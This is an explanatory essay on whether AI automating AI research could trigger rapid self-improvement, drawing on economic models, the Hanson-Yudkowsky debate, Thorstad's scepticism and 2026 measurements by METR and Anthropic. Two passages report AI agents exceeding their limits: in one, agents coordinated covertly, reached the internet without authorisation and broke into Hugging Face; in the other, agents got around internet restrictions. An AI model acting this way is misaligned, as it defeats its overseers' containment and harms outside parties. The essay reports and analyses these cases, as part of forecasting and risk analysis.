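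Suppose $100 of machines, including the chips that run AI, can produce $100 of output a year without any workers. If the economy invests a quarter of that output in new machines and $5 worth of old ones wear out, it ends the year with $120 of machines. Output then grows by 20% a year and doubles in less than four years, with no improvement in technology. This is very fast by historical standards, but the growth rate stays constant instead of rising explosively. If research later doubled what each machine could produce, growth would rise to 45% a year.

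Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude from their review of economic models that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up that change but might not cause it alone. This fits Jones and Tonetti's calculation that perfecting what software already does would add little to output. But growth can keep accelerating only if technology improves, so in the models Trammell and Korinek review, research becomes essential once other work is automated.

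The main disagreement is over whether AI research will be automated before other work. Chan and colleagues think it may well be automated before most other work. It is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. AI companies also have more data on their own workflows than on anyone else's, and a strong competitive reason to automate them. Erdil and Barnett's argument gives stronger support to the claim that fully automating research requires broad abilities than to the claim that greatly accelerating it does. AI that did 90% of a laboratory's research could speed it up considerably, even if that AI had no use in a hospital or on a building site. If AI research is automated first, revenue from other industries will fund little of the early acceleration.

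### "AI as normal technology"

AI that could do most jobs would still earn little until people used it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that adoption will be the main source of delay. They compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. Each stage has its own speed. Researchers may improve a method in weeks, but a hospital that wants to use it has to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

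Electrification is one of their main examples. Factory owners gained little by replacing the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work to suit electric power.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI can learn much of what it needs only through use. Organisations have a lot of unwritten knowledge, and when mistakes are dangerous, developers have to expand slowly while they collect evidence. Self-driving cars needed years of experience on real roads, and better algorithms could not replace all of it. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor kept this position but explained that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

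Evidence from businesses is consistent with slow adoption. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. Executives may be poor judges of a technology that is changing so quickly, and the three years before the survey included models much weaker than today's. Still, the gains they reported and expected are much smaller than a broad economic acceleration would produce.

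The argument from slow adoption applies much less to a takeoff driven by software on chips that AI developers already own than to one driven by the whole economy. An AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day training ends, without waiting for customers, regulators or a redesigned factory. Slow adoption elsewhere would hold back that research mainly by reducing the money available for chips. Cunningham and colleagues add that if progress continues to depend on more compute, even minor obstacles to deployment will slow revenue and therefore further growth in compute.

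### Effects that do not wait for adoption

A narrow acceleration could also have large effects well before the economy adjusts. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies best to benefits that depend on many organisations changing how they work, but some effects require only a few users, or don't require anyone to choose to adopt the technology.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that the costs of adjustment may rise with the speed of change, as some economists believe happened when Chinese imports displaced American manufacturing workers. If 3% of the people in an occupation retire every year, the occupation can shrink by about a quarter over ten years without anyone losing a job. But if demand for the occupation's work falls by that much in one year, retirements cover only a small part of the loss. Programmers might face such a change early, because their work is easy to check and their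 employers are used to adopting new software.

Harm can also spread faster than protection. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads on its own, but people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine and give it to each patient. This is a serious concern about advanced AI in general, but it follows less clearly from narrow acceleration. If progress in biology depends on slow experiments, AI may not get much better at designing viruses even as it improves quickly in mathematics and code.

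Computer security is a better example, since it depends on exactly the skills that a narrow acceleration would improve first. AI agents can also affect a company's security without the company adopting them. In July 2026, OpenAI ran roughly 1,200 internal agents on cybersecurity evaluations, each supposedly isolated from the others. According to Chan and colleagues, agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to obtain private information.

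Chan and colleagues acknowledge that defenders could use the same abilities, and that both sides might keep pace with each other in a mostly digital field. They also think society may have more time to respond to the wider dangers if AI surpasses people in a few fields long before the rest. In computer security, the response also depends partly on adoption, because a fix written in minutes protects a hospital or a water company only after someone there installs it.

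## What evolution, chess and past growth show about returns to intelligence

Long before anyone had data on AI research, people argued about the returns to reinvested intelligence using evidence from human evolution, chess programs, computer chips and economic growth. They drew opposite conclusions from much the same facts. Much of the disagreement is about whether whatever made the improvements was itself getting better. Generations of engineers improved computer chips, for example, but each generation had the same kind of brain as the last. Such a record helps to estimate r because it shows how quickly improvements get harder to find, but loop strength also depends on what would happen if the engineers improved along with the chips, which the record can't show.

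### Hominid brains

Yudkowsky bases his case for a hard takeoff largely on the evolution of hominids (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees). The human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. Under natural selection, that energy has to provide as much reproductive advantage in the brain as it would elsewhere, such as in the immune system.

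Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with less energy. If extra thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink, just as someone whose room is already bright enough spends less on electricity after buying more efficient bulbs. Hominid brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that better brain design made additional brain tissue more valuable and that the returns to thinking had not collapsed.

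He also looks at the timing. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each advance had needed ten times as much evolution as the one before, the second interval should have been much longer than the first. But these are just three fossils with well-known names, and the two advances may not have been equally large. Selection for intelligence may also have become much stronger over time, which would hide diminishing returns.

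Yudkowsky replies that there is a limit to how much it could hide. A mutation that gives its bearers a reproductive advantage of s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread in a population of N. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, the probability is 6% and the time is 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.3%, the probability falls to 0.6% and the time rises to 8,750 generations. If successive mutations had brought much smaller advantages, brain evolution would nearly have stopped. He acknowledges, however, that small gains in intelligence could have brought large reproductive advantages if, say, everyone competed to mate with whoever seemed slightly cleverer.

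Part of the difference between humans and chimpanzees may also come from language, a gain that can happen only once. After hominids learned to talk, knowledge could accumulate across many people and generations, and a larger brain would not repeat that step. Yudkowsky accepts that hominids crossed such thresholds but doubts that such a young species has crossed all the important ones. The ability of AI systems to copy themselves could be another threshold.

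The fossil record is also subject to a selection effect, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study it. Suppose many people each have five hours to pick five locks, and every lock takes longer than five hours on average. The few who open all five will tend to have spent about the same time on each, however much the locks differ in difficulty. A very hard step can therefore look easy in the record of a success. Yudkowsky argues that the few million years since *Australopithecus* are too short to contain a hard step of this kind, so any such step probably came earlier.

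As brains improved, evolution kept working through the same process of mutation, recombination and selection, and *Homo erectus* contributed no ideas to the design of its descendants. The record therefore shows the returns to an improvement process that did not itself improve. To argue from this record to a takeoff, Yudkowsky replaces the steady pressure of selection with the intelligence of the system being improved.

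If constant selection pressure adds a constant amount of intelligence per million years, then a system that improves itself in proportion to its own intelligence grows exponentially, which corresponds to a loop strength of exactly 1. Growth faster than exponential needs returns that are better than linear. Yudkowsky describes the growth of hominid brains as linear or somewhat faster, but he says that stronger selection for intelligence could explain the excess. The fossils are therefore good evidence against his "fizzle", since human intelligence did not require a brain a hundred times as large, but they don't show that loop strength would be above 1. Exponential growth could still be fast enough for a hard takeoff, but its speed would depend on how quickly AI can redesign itself, and we can't infer that from fossils.

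### Chess programs and computer chips

Returns are easier to measure in chess because programs have Elo ratings, in which a given gap between two players always implies the same expected score. Each doubling of an unchanged program's computing power adds roughly the same number of points. On its own, this looks like the fizzle, since steady gains require exponentially more computing power.

But the programs also improved. By Yudkowsky's figures, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, performed 11.8 billion operations a second and had a rating of about 2,700. The later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion operations a second on an ordinary processor. A 500-point gap means the stronger player should score about 95%, although the two ratings come from different sets of games. Rybka was much better with a fifth of the computation, and chess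 programmers had far fewer resources than the companies improving the chips.

People wrote both programs, and neither program designed its successor, so chess is evidence about the returns that human programmers get. The comparison also leaves out how much work went into the improvement. Researchers who tried to measure that work for the chess engine Stockfish estimate an r of 0.83.

Computer chips raise the same problem. In 2001, Yudkowsky asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his forecast of computer speeds followed the same trend even after computers became a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that the trend would continue because of superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect, because engineers produce the trend and faster engineers should produce a faster one. If the engineers ran on the computers they designed, speed would become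 infinite by a fixed date, as in Solomonoff's model.

He does not take that result literally, and he now expects chips to matter much less than algorithms. But he does argue that any steady rise in difficulty steep enough to prevent an explosion would also have limited human engineers to slower-than-exponential progress, and their progress was in fact exponential.

The claim holds only if research effort stays constant. With an r of 0.8 and research effort growing by 10% a year, human engineers would improve chips by 8% a year indefinitely. This progress is exponential, even though an r of 0.8 is too low for self-sustaining acceleration. Yudkowsky does note that Intel's research spending grew exponentially and that its chips improved even faster. He credits Carl Shulman, who took part in the 2008 debate, with the observation that Intel does not employ 343 million people. Data from Bloom and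 his co-authors give an r of nearly 5 for chips, so faster engineers probably would have sped up Moore's law considerably. But this conclusion comes from comparing progress with effort, and the same comparison for AI software gives values close to 1.

### Hanson's imaginary tool company

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts from their 2008 dispute, which opens with an imaginary company called UberTool that has found a set of tools useful for improving each other. The company plans to improve them in secret over many rounds, then emerge with costs so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He says that tools have always helped to improve other tools, but that bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly. He counts no more than three in human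 history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson's real-life example is Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968, the team could demonstrate hypertext, video conferencing and email to about a thousand computer professionals. Few people have had such a head start in such an important technology. Yet the team did not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped the team much. Useful tools depend on thousands of small insights that usually accumulate across a large community of people who build and use them.

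As Engelbart's tools improved, the people who used them got better only at tasks for which the tools were useful. If a fifth of a team's time goes into writing and finding documents, even perfect software for those tasks raises its output by only 25%. The loop was weak, whatever the value of r, because better tools added little to research effort. Yudkowsky gave a similar answer at the time in a comment on one of Hanson's posts, attributing Engelbart's failure largely to low "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. AI that does most of the research would have much higher recursivity than a mouse and a text editor.

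This answer does not refute the argument about thousands of small insights. Computer chess supports Hanson here, because progress sped up after programmers began to publish their code and copy each other's improvements. Yudkowsky says that this, together with Hanson's arguments, moved him significantly towards taking seriously a takeoff spread across many projects. A laboratory with a million AI researchers might produce many of the insights that once required a whole community of developers. Replacing the community of users would be harder, because they discover a tool's faults by trying to use it for their own work.

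But Hanson's point is more about the returns to a single project than about overall returns. The field could still accelerate, as in Burtsev's model.

### Extrapolating from past growth

Hanson himself expected very fast growth. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, he lists perhaps four occasions when a faster form of growth appeared with little warning: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. From these transitions he estimated that the next might bring a doubling time of a week to a month. He pictured the whole economy speeding up as people ran copies of human minds on computers, with no single machine outpacing the rest by redesigning itself.

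Hanson called this method the "outside view", a term from research on planning. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by imagining each trip to the shops. Predicting how AI will improve itself by telling a detailed story is like imagining each trip. Hanson thought it was far too easy to invent new concepts for such stories, and that a concept should first prove useful in familiar cases.

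Yudkowsky objects that nothing in the past closely resembles self-improving AI in the way that last year's shopping resembles this year's. People therefore pick different comparisons and get different answers. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and someone in an online discussion chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have so far always been wrong.

He prefers to look for the causes behind a curve and cites the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had long observed that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. When the US central bank tried to exploit this by allowing more inflation, employers and workers came to expect it and the relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that a pattern observed under one policy may not hold under another. A growth curve observed while human brains stayed the same may also fail once researchers' intelligence starts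 to improve.

The Lucas critique is a good reason not to extend past growth rates unchanged, but it does not show whether they will rise or fall. Yudkowsky concedes that models with many hidden causes are hard to fit to limited data. Hanson has even less data, with only about four transitions over 600 million years from which to forecast doubling times to within a few weeks.

### Chollet on environment and science

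François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, rejected both kinds of explosion in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. He wrote that most people with extraordinarily high IQs lead fairly ordinary lives because their circumstances limit what they can do. He also thought that most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions, so improving one mind would achieve little unless everything around it improved too.

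Yudkowsky published a reply the same year. One of his main points was that some brains gain far more than others from the same environment. A chimpanzee that grows up among people, with access to their books and tools, does not become a scientist. This answers the claim that better brains would make little difference, but not the more modest claim that a better brain soon needs new experiments and tools to make further progress.

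Chollet also argued that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, yet it has progressed at a roughly constant pace while the number of researchers has grown exponentially. Yudkowsky had conceded much of this in 2013. The number of scientific papers published worldwide doubles about every 27 years, but he thought it extremely questionable that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. If each doubling of effort brings the same amount of progress, returns are logarithmic, as in the fizzle.

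He suspected that social factors dilute the average researcher's contribution about as fast as new researchers join. He also mentioned a less cynical explanation, that later discoveries are harder. Dilution lowers λ, and AI systems doing research might avoid some of it because they do not compete for grants or careers. They would still face the greater difficulty, which raises β.

The evidence is also weaker than it sounds, because scientific progress has no agreed unit. Semiconductor physics might produce one important advance per decade, which is linear progress, while the chips those advances make possible improve exponentially. Scientists' instruments also improved during this period, as Chollet says, but their brains did not. Science therefore has some feedback, but faster instruments leave much of a scientist's work as slow as before.

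### Thorstad's five doubts

*Against the singularity hypothesis* makes a more systematic case for scepticism. Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level. He questions only the accelerating growth that is supposed to follow. Advocates typically imagine a machine hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as a person. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold rise would take 20 years. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it takes less than 18 months, after which intelligence becomes infinite.

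Thorstad's first doubt is that such growth is very unlikely in advance, so claims of it need strong evidence. His second is that good ideas run out. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than 40 drugs approved in the United States; by the 2000s it led to less than one. He argues that better researchers would face the same shortage of easy ideas, because it comes from the problem, not the researchers. A small decline in productivity also compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

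He also points to bottlenecks and physical limits. If one component of an algorithm is hard to improve, improving the others helps little. New hardware still requires mines, factories and power stations, and the smallest transistors are already about ten atoms across.

Finally, he doubts that intelligence keeps up with the quantities that have grown fast. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

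Thorstad finds that the leading arguments for the hypothesis do not overcome these doubts. Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, whose relatively small advantage in intelligence let him design a computer, while an average person could design nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when all the easy ideas were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have done his work.

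In Bostrom's model, the rate of improvement in AI equals the design effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each further gain requires. He gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low. Once engineers had a working computer emulation of a human brain, for instance, they could quickly simplify it to run faster, and an AI trained on a small collection of text could go on to learn from a whole library. Thorstad accepts that such improvements are plausible but sees no reason to expect them to continue long enough for an intelligence explosion.

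The abstract of the 2022 working-paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis* calls the growth assumptions "implausible", while the published version calls them "undersupported". "Undersupported" fits the argument better. Thorstad explains in a footnote that declining research productivity concerns how much improvement *fixed* research inputs produce. The figures for drugs and chips are therefore evidence about β and r, but they don't show how much research effort would grow if each improvement supplied more and better researchers. Thorstad also notes that many models of an intelligence explosion already include declining productivity.

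Software can improve a great deal even if returns fall steadily. Suppose it first improves by half a doubling, the next gain is 1.3 times as large, and this ratio falls by 5% on every turn. Gains start to shrink after six turns, but by the time they die away, the software is about 2,700 times as good. If the ratio starts at 1.1, the software ends up only about 27 times as good. Thorstad is right that a small decline compounds, but the outcome depends just as much on the initial returns, and we cannot determine those for AI from his examples in other fields.

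The argument from performance has a measurement problem. Elo is a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR's time horizons are now a candidate, although they grew while compute and staff were growing too. A feedback loop also doesn't require a chip with 33 million times the transistors to be 33 million times as intelligent. The extra transistors could run many more copies of the same AI researcher, up to the limits on how many can usefully work at once.

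Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad and agree that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, but they single out recursive self-improvement as a factor that could significantly raise the growth rate of AI capabilities. The two positions are compatible, because Thorstad says that declining productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. His argument is therefore a stronger reason to think an acceleration would be limited than to think none could happen.

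### Loops in which the researchers changed

In a few historical cases, progress produced tools that made the people behind it more productive. Chip designers have long relied on computers, and Yudkowsky notes that a processor with two billion transistors would be impossible to design without them. He also cites a graph in which the number of books written in Europe rises faster than exponentially after the invention of the printing press, which let authors learn from many more predecessors. In both cases, the feedback covered only part of people's work, because the tools did not change their brains.

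World population is a longer-running example of feedback through the number of researchers. More people had more ideas, which improved farming and medicine and so supported more people. Thorstad uses population to show that an accelerating curve can mislead. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 implied that it would become infinite in 2026. The actual figure this year is a little over 8 billion, and the United Nations projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

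The acceleration ended mainly because people had fewer children as they became richer, not because they ran out of ways to grow more food. Further progress therefore added fewer potential researchers, which weakened the link from progress to research effort. In AI, that link depends on whether laboratories keep using better software to do more research, and they have a strong commercial reason to do so as long as it is profitable.

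## What measurements of AI research in 2026 show

AI laboratories can measure how much better software adds to their research, at least roughly, and in 2026 they began to publish figures.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to make a first estimate of loop strength. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale, and they multiply three quantities:

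loop strength = r × ECI points per unit of software progress × research effort per ECI point

They set r to 1. For the second quantity, they compare models trained with different amounts of compute and find that each 2.7-fold increase (a factor of e) adds about 6.5 points. They assume that a 2.7-fold improvement in software adds the same amount. Loop strength then reaches 1 if each point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at this threshold if replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

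Nobody has measured the third quantity directly. Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of 0.56.

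Two of the paper's authors describe the calibration in a METR note as "very loose" and a first draft. Reasonable adjustments to a single input change the result substantially.

| Change to the calculation | Loop strength |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| AI makes staff twice as productive, not four times | 0.28 |
| Staff are four times as productive, but labour is only a third of research effort | 0.19 |
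| Software improves tenfold a year, not threefold | 1.2 |
| Software improves tenfold a year and research effort also grows tenfold | 0.56 |

The fourfold figure is the weakest input. It is the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, and Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In addition, the poll asked about Mythos Preview, but Cunningham and colleagues used a different model's score.

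However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If the first eight points made staff a third more productive and the next eight tripled their output, the total increase would still be fourfold, but the return over the last eight points would be almost 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising.

The return can also be estimated from research spending. Older studies imply that one ECI point is worth as much to a laboratory as 15% to 30% more inference compute for its AI researchers. If AI labour accounts for half of research spending, each point raises research effort by 7.5% to 15%, and even the most favourable figure only just reaches the threshold. For the return to be 9%, AI labour would have to account for 29% to 58% of spending. Cunningham and colleagues think its share is still low, which suggests that 9% is too high. But no laboratory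 has published this share, and the studies used different tasks and earlier models.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck. Code that waits for review does not speed up research, and some of the extra code is for cleanup and tools that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write.

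Anthropic tests research ability more directly by giving each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. But Anthropic sets the goal and scoring method in advance, and the gain applies to one small program with limited waste to remove.

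To test its models' judgement, Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked the models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of Anthropic's best model of November 2025 51% of the time and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. Because every case began with a human mistake, the result does not show that Claude chooses better than researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, if the judge is reliable.

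In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined Slack messages and other work records and rated its research on a six-level scale from Epoch AI. At the fourth level, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At the fifth, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at one of these two levels, and none was fully autonomous.

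The index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. If the work that Claude leads took no human time and everything else took as long as before, the same staff could do 35% more. With labour at a third of research effort, total effort would then rise by only 11%. Claude's help with the other tasks could make the true gain larger, while supervision and repeated attempts could make it smaller.

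OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Since this counts only successes, agents must have completed fewer than half of all such tasks alone. But an agent that needs ten minutes of help with a six-hour task still saves most of a working day, so this figure doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's research has become.

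In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the overall speed-up was just under two, and it considered a larger speed-up plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

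### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They compared progress before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores grew 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

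That interval understates the uncertainty. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimates the true speed-up on well-defined tasks at between 1.3 and 3 times. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included.

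Including the unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. It also makes it much harder to defend the view that the pace jumped once, at Mythos, and was otherwise unchanged. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone could reach that view by looking only at Anthropic's public models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If so, software progress must have sped up by much more than 1.9 times. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency threefold, which is close to the industry rates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Software then supplies only 42% of the growth in effective compute. For the total to grow 1.9 times as fast while training compute grows at the same rate as before, software has to improve about 3.1 times as fast, or 31-fold a year. A change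 in software progress can therefore be hard to detect while compute is growing, because doubling its pace would speed up capability progress by only 42%.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the present acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the latest internal model made them 12 times as productive, but METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. Individual gains also do not simply carry over to a whole company. Even if staff produced 12 times as much, and labour accounted for a third of research effort, that effort would rise only 2.3-fold.

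METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in this conclusion. The public cannot check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts this drawback in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but says that revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up research but finds it hard to say by how much.

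After the report, several forecasters predicted that very advanced AI would arrive sooner than they had previously expected. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes revisions by the AI Futures Project and by Paul Christiano, who now expects very rapid progress soon. These revisions should not count as separate evidence, since they respond to the same report.

### A faster pace does not reveal loop strength

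Even a reliable doubling of pace would not show that loop strength is above 1. The next table uses the same growth rates for compute and software, sets λ and β to 1, and assumes that outside research inputs triple every year. AI feedback begins on the first day, and the table shows the pace of capability growth relative to the pace before feedback began.

| Loop strength | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
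|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.9 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 1.1 | 1.4 times | 2.2 times | 20 times |

After one year, all three cases fall within METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the pace in October 2026. A year later they would be easy to tell apart. The table also suggests that something besides gradual feedback sped up progress. Even with the strongest loop, progress averages only 1.4 times as fast over the first year, whereas METR's estimate for the year since October 2025 is 1.9. A one-time jump in research effort, such as the arrival of agents that can work for hours, could explain the difference. Such a jump speeds up progress immediately, but the strength of the loop depends on whether the next improvement in AI produces another jump.

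### Public benchmarks and time horizons

The best score on the public ECI has risen at a roughly constant yearly rate since 2024. Low returns would explain this well, but a strong loop that has only just begun would also fit, because the differences in the first column of the table are too small to see in benchmark data. The constant rate is also compatible with AI already contributing to research, since ideas get harder to find and AI labour may be supplying some of the extra effort needed to maintain the pace.

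Public scores can also lag behind the laboratories' unreleased models. In May 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an acceleration led by Anthropic might have begun, but that it was too early to tell. Unreleased models later strengthened the case for an acceleration, but outsiders could not see them.

METR's time horizons have doubled faster in recent years, but much of this change came before AI could have helped much with research. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and 6 hours in 2025. These figures imply that horizons grew eightfold, then tenfold, then ninefold. The figures are rounded, and the models were not released at equal intervals, but they show no clear acceleration while coding agents were spreading.

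METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, because it had too few longer tasks. The shortage of tasks had already made estimates for earlier models uncertain. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, and notes that the test had only 14 samples. Clark reports that METR researcher Ajeya Cotra considers a horizon of about 100 hours by the end of 2026 reasonable. That would be 17 times the 2025 figure and an acceleration, but METR would need a new set of tasks to detect it.

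### Naam's argument

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that these trends are what a weak loop would produce. AI's role in research has grown quickly, but he sees no corresponding rise in the rate of progress. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, which puts loop strength at about 0.1 to 0.2. This is close to the 0.19 in the earlier table for the case where AI multiplies the output of staff but labour is only a third of research effort.

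Noahpinion argues in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, and that diminishing returns mean faster progress needs exponentially more compute and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but find that each further step takes more resources than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

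Naam's comparison of automation with progress is a good test in principle, but automation had had little time to affect progress. The share of work that Claude led rose between February and August 2026, and many of the models that the public could test by September were in development before most of that rise. If the share adds only about a tenth to research effort, as in the earlier example, nobody could detect the effect in a few months of benchmark scores. A loop that weak would support Naam's view, but he could not show from the flat trend alone that the loop is weak.

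He published in September, before METR's assessment, and his claim that there was no sign of acceleration is now the weakest part of his case, though his other points are unaffected. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objects that AI went very suddenly from useless to extremely good at mathematics, and expects the same in AI research. If Patel is right, past returns are a poor guide to the next few years. But a proof is much easier to check than a new training method, so the jump in mathematics is only moderate evidence for a similar one in AI research.

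### Pauses in training

Developers also paused some of their own training in 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its latest models' reinforcement learning for two weeks. It paused training of its most capable models again in September, after its agents got around restrictions on their internet access. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

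These pauses would slow progress whether returns were high or low. If a laboratory loses six weeks in a year, a true speed-up of 1.9 times shows up as only 1.7. Delayed releases distort public data even more, because scores stay flat while a company improves its models internally, then jump when it releases them. A slowdown in late 2026 or a burst of progress after the pauses end would therefore be poor evidence of how high returns are. To correct for this, outsiders would need to know when each training run took place and how much compute it used.

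### Data that would settle the question

Cunningham and colleagues want laboratories to publish several kinds of data, including training compute. Reliable compute figures for models released since 2024 would show how quickly software efficiency is improving, and measurements at several scales would show how much of the gain depends on larger training runs. If research effort were also known, these data could distinguish between a loop strength of 0.56 and one of 1.2 in the earlier calculation.

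Measuring research effort would require laboratories to report what they spend on staff, experiments, data and AI labour over time. Total spending is hard to interpret because compute gets cheaper while salaries do not, so Cunningham and colleagues also ask for a price index covering both. They want staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers and senior staff from junior staff.

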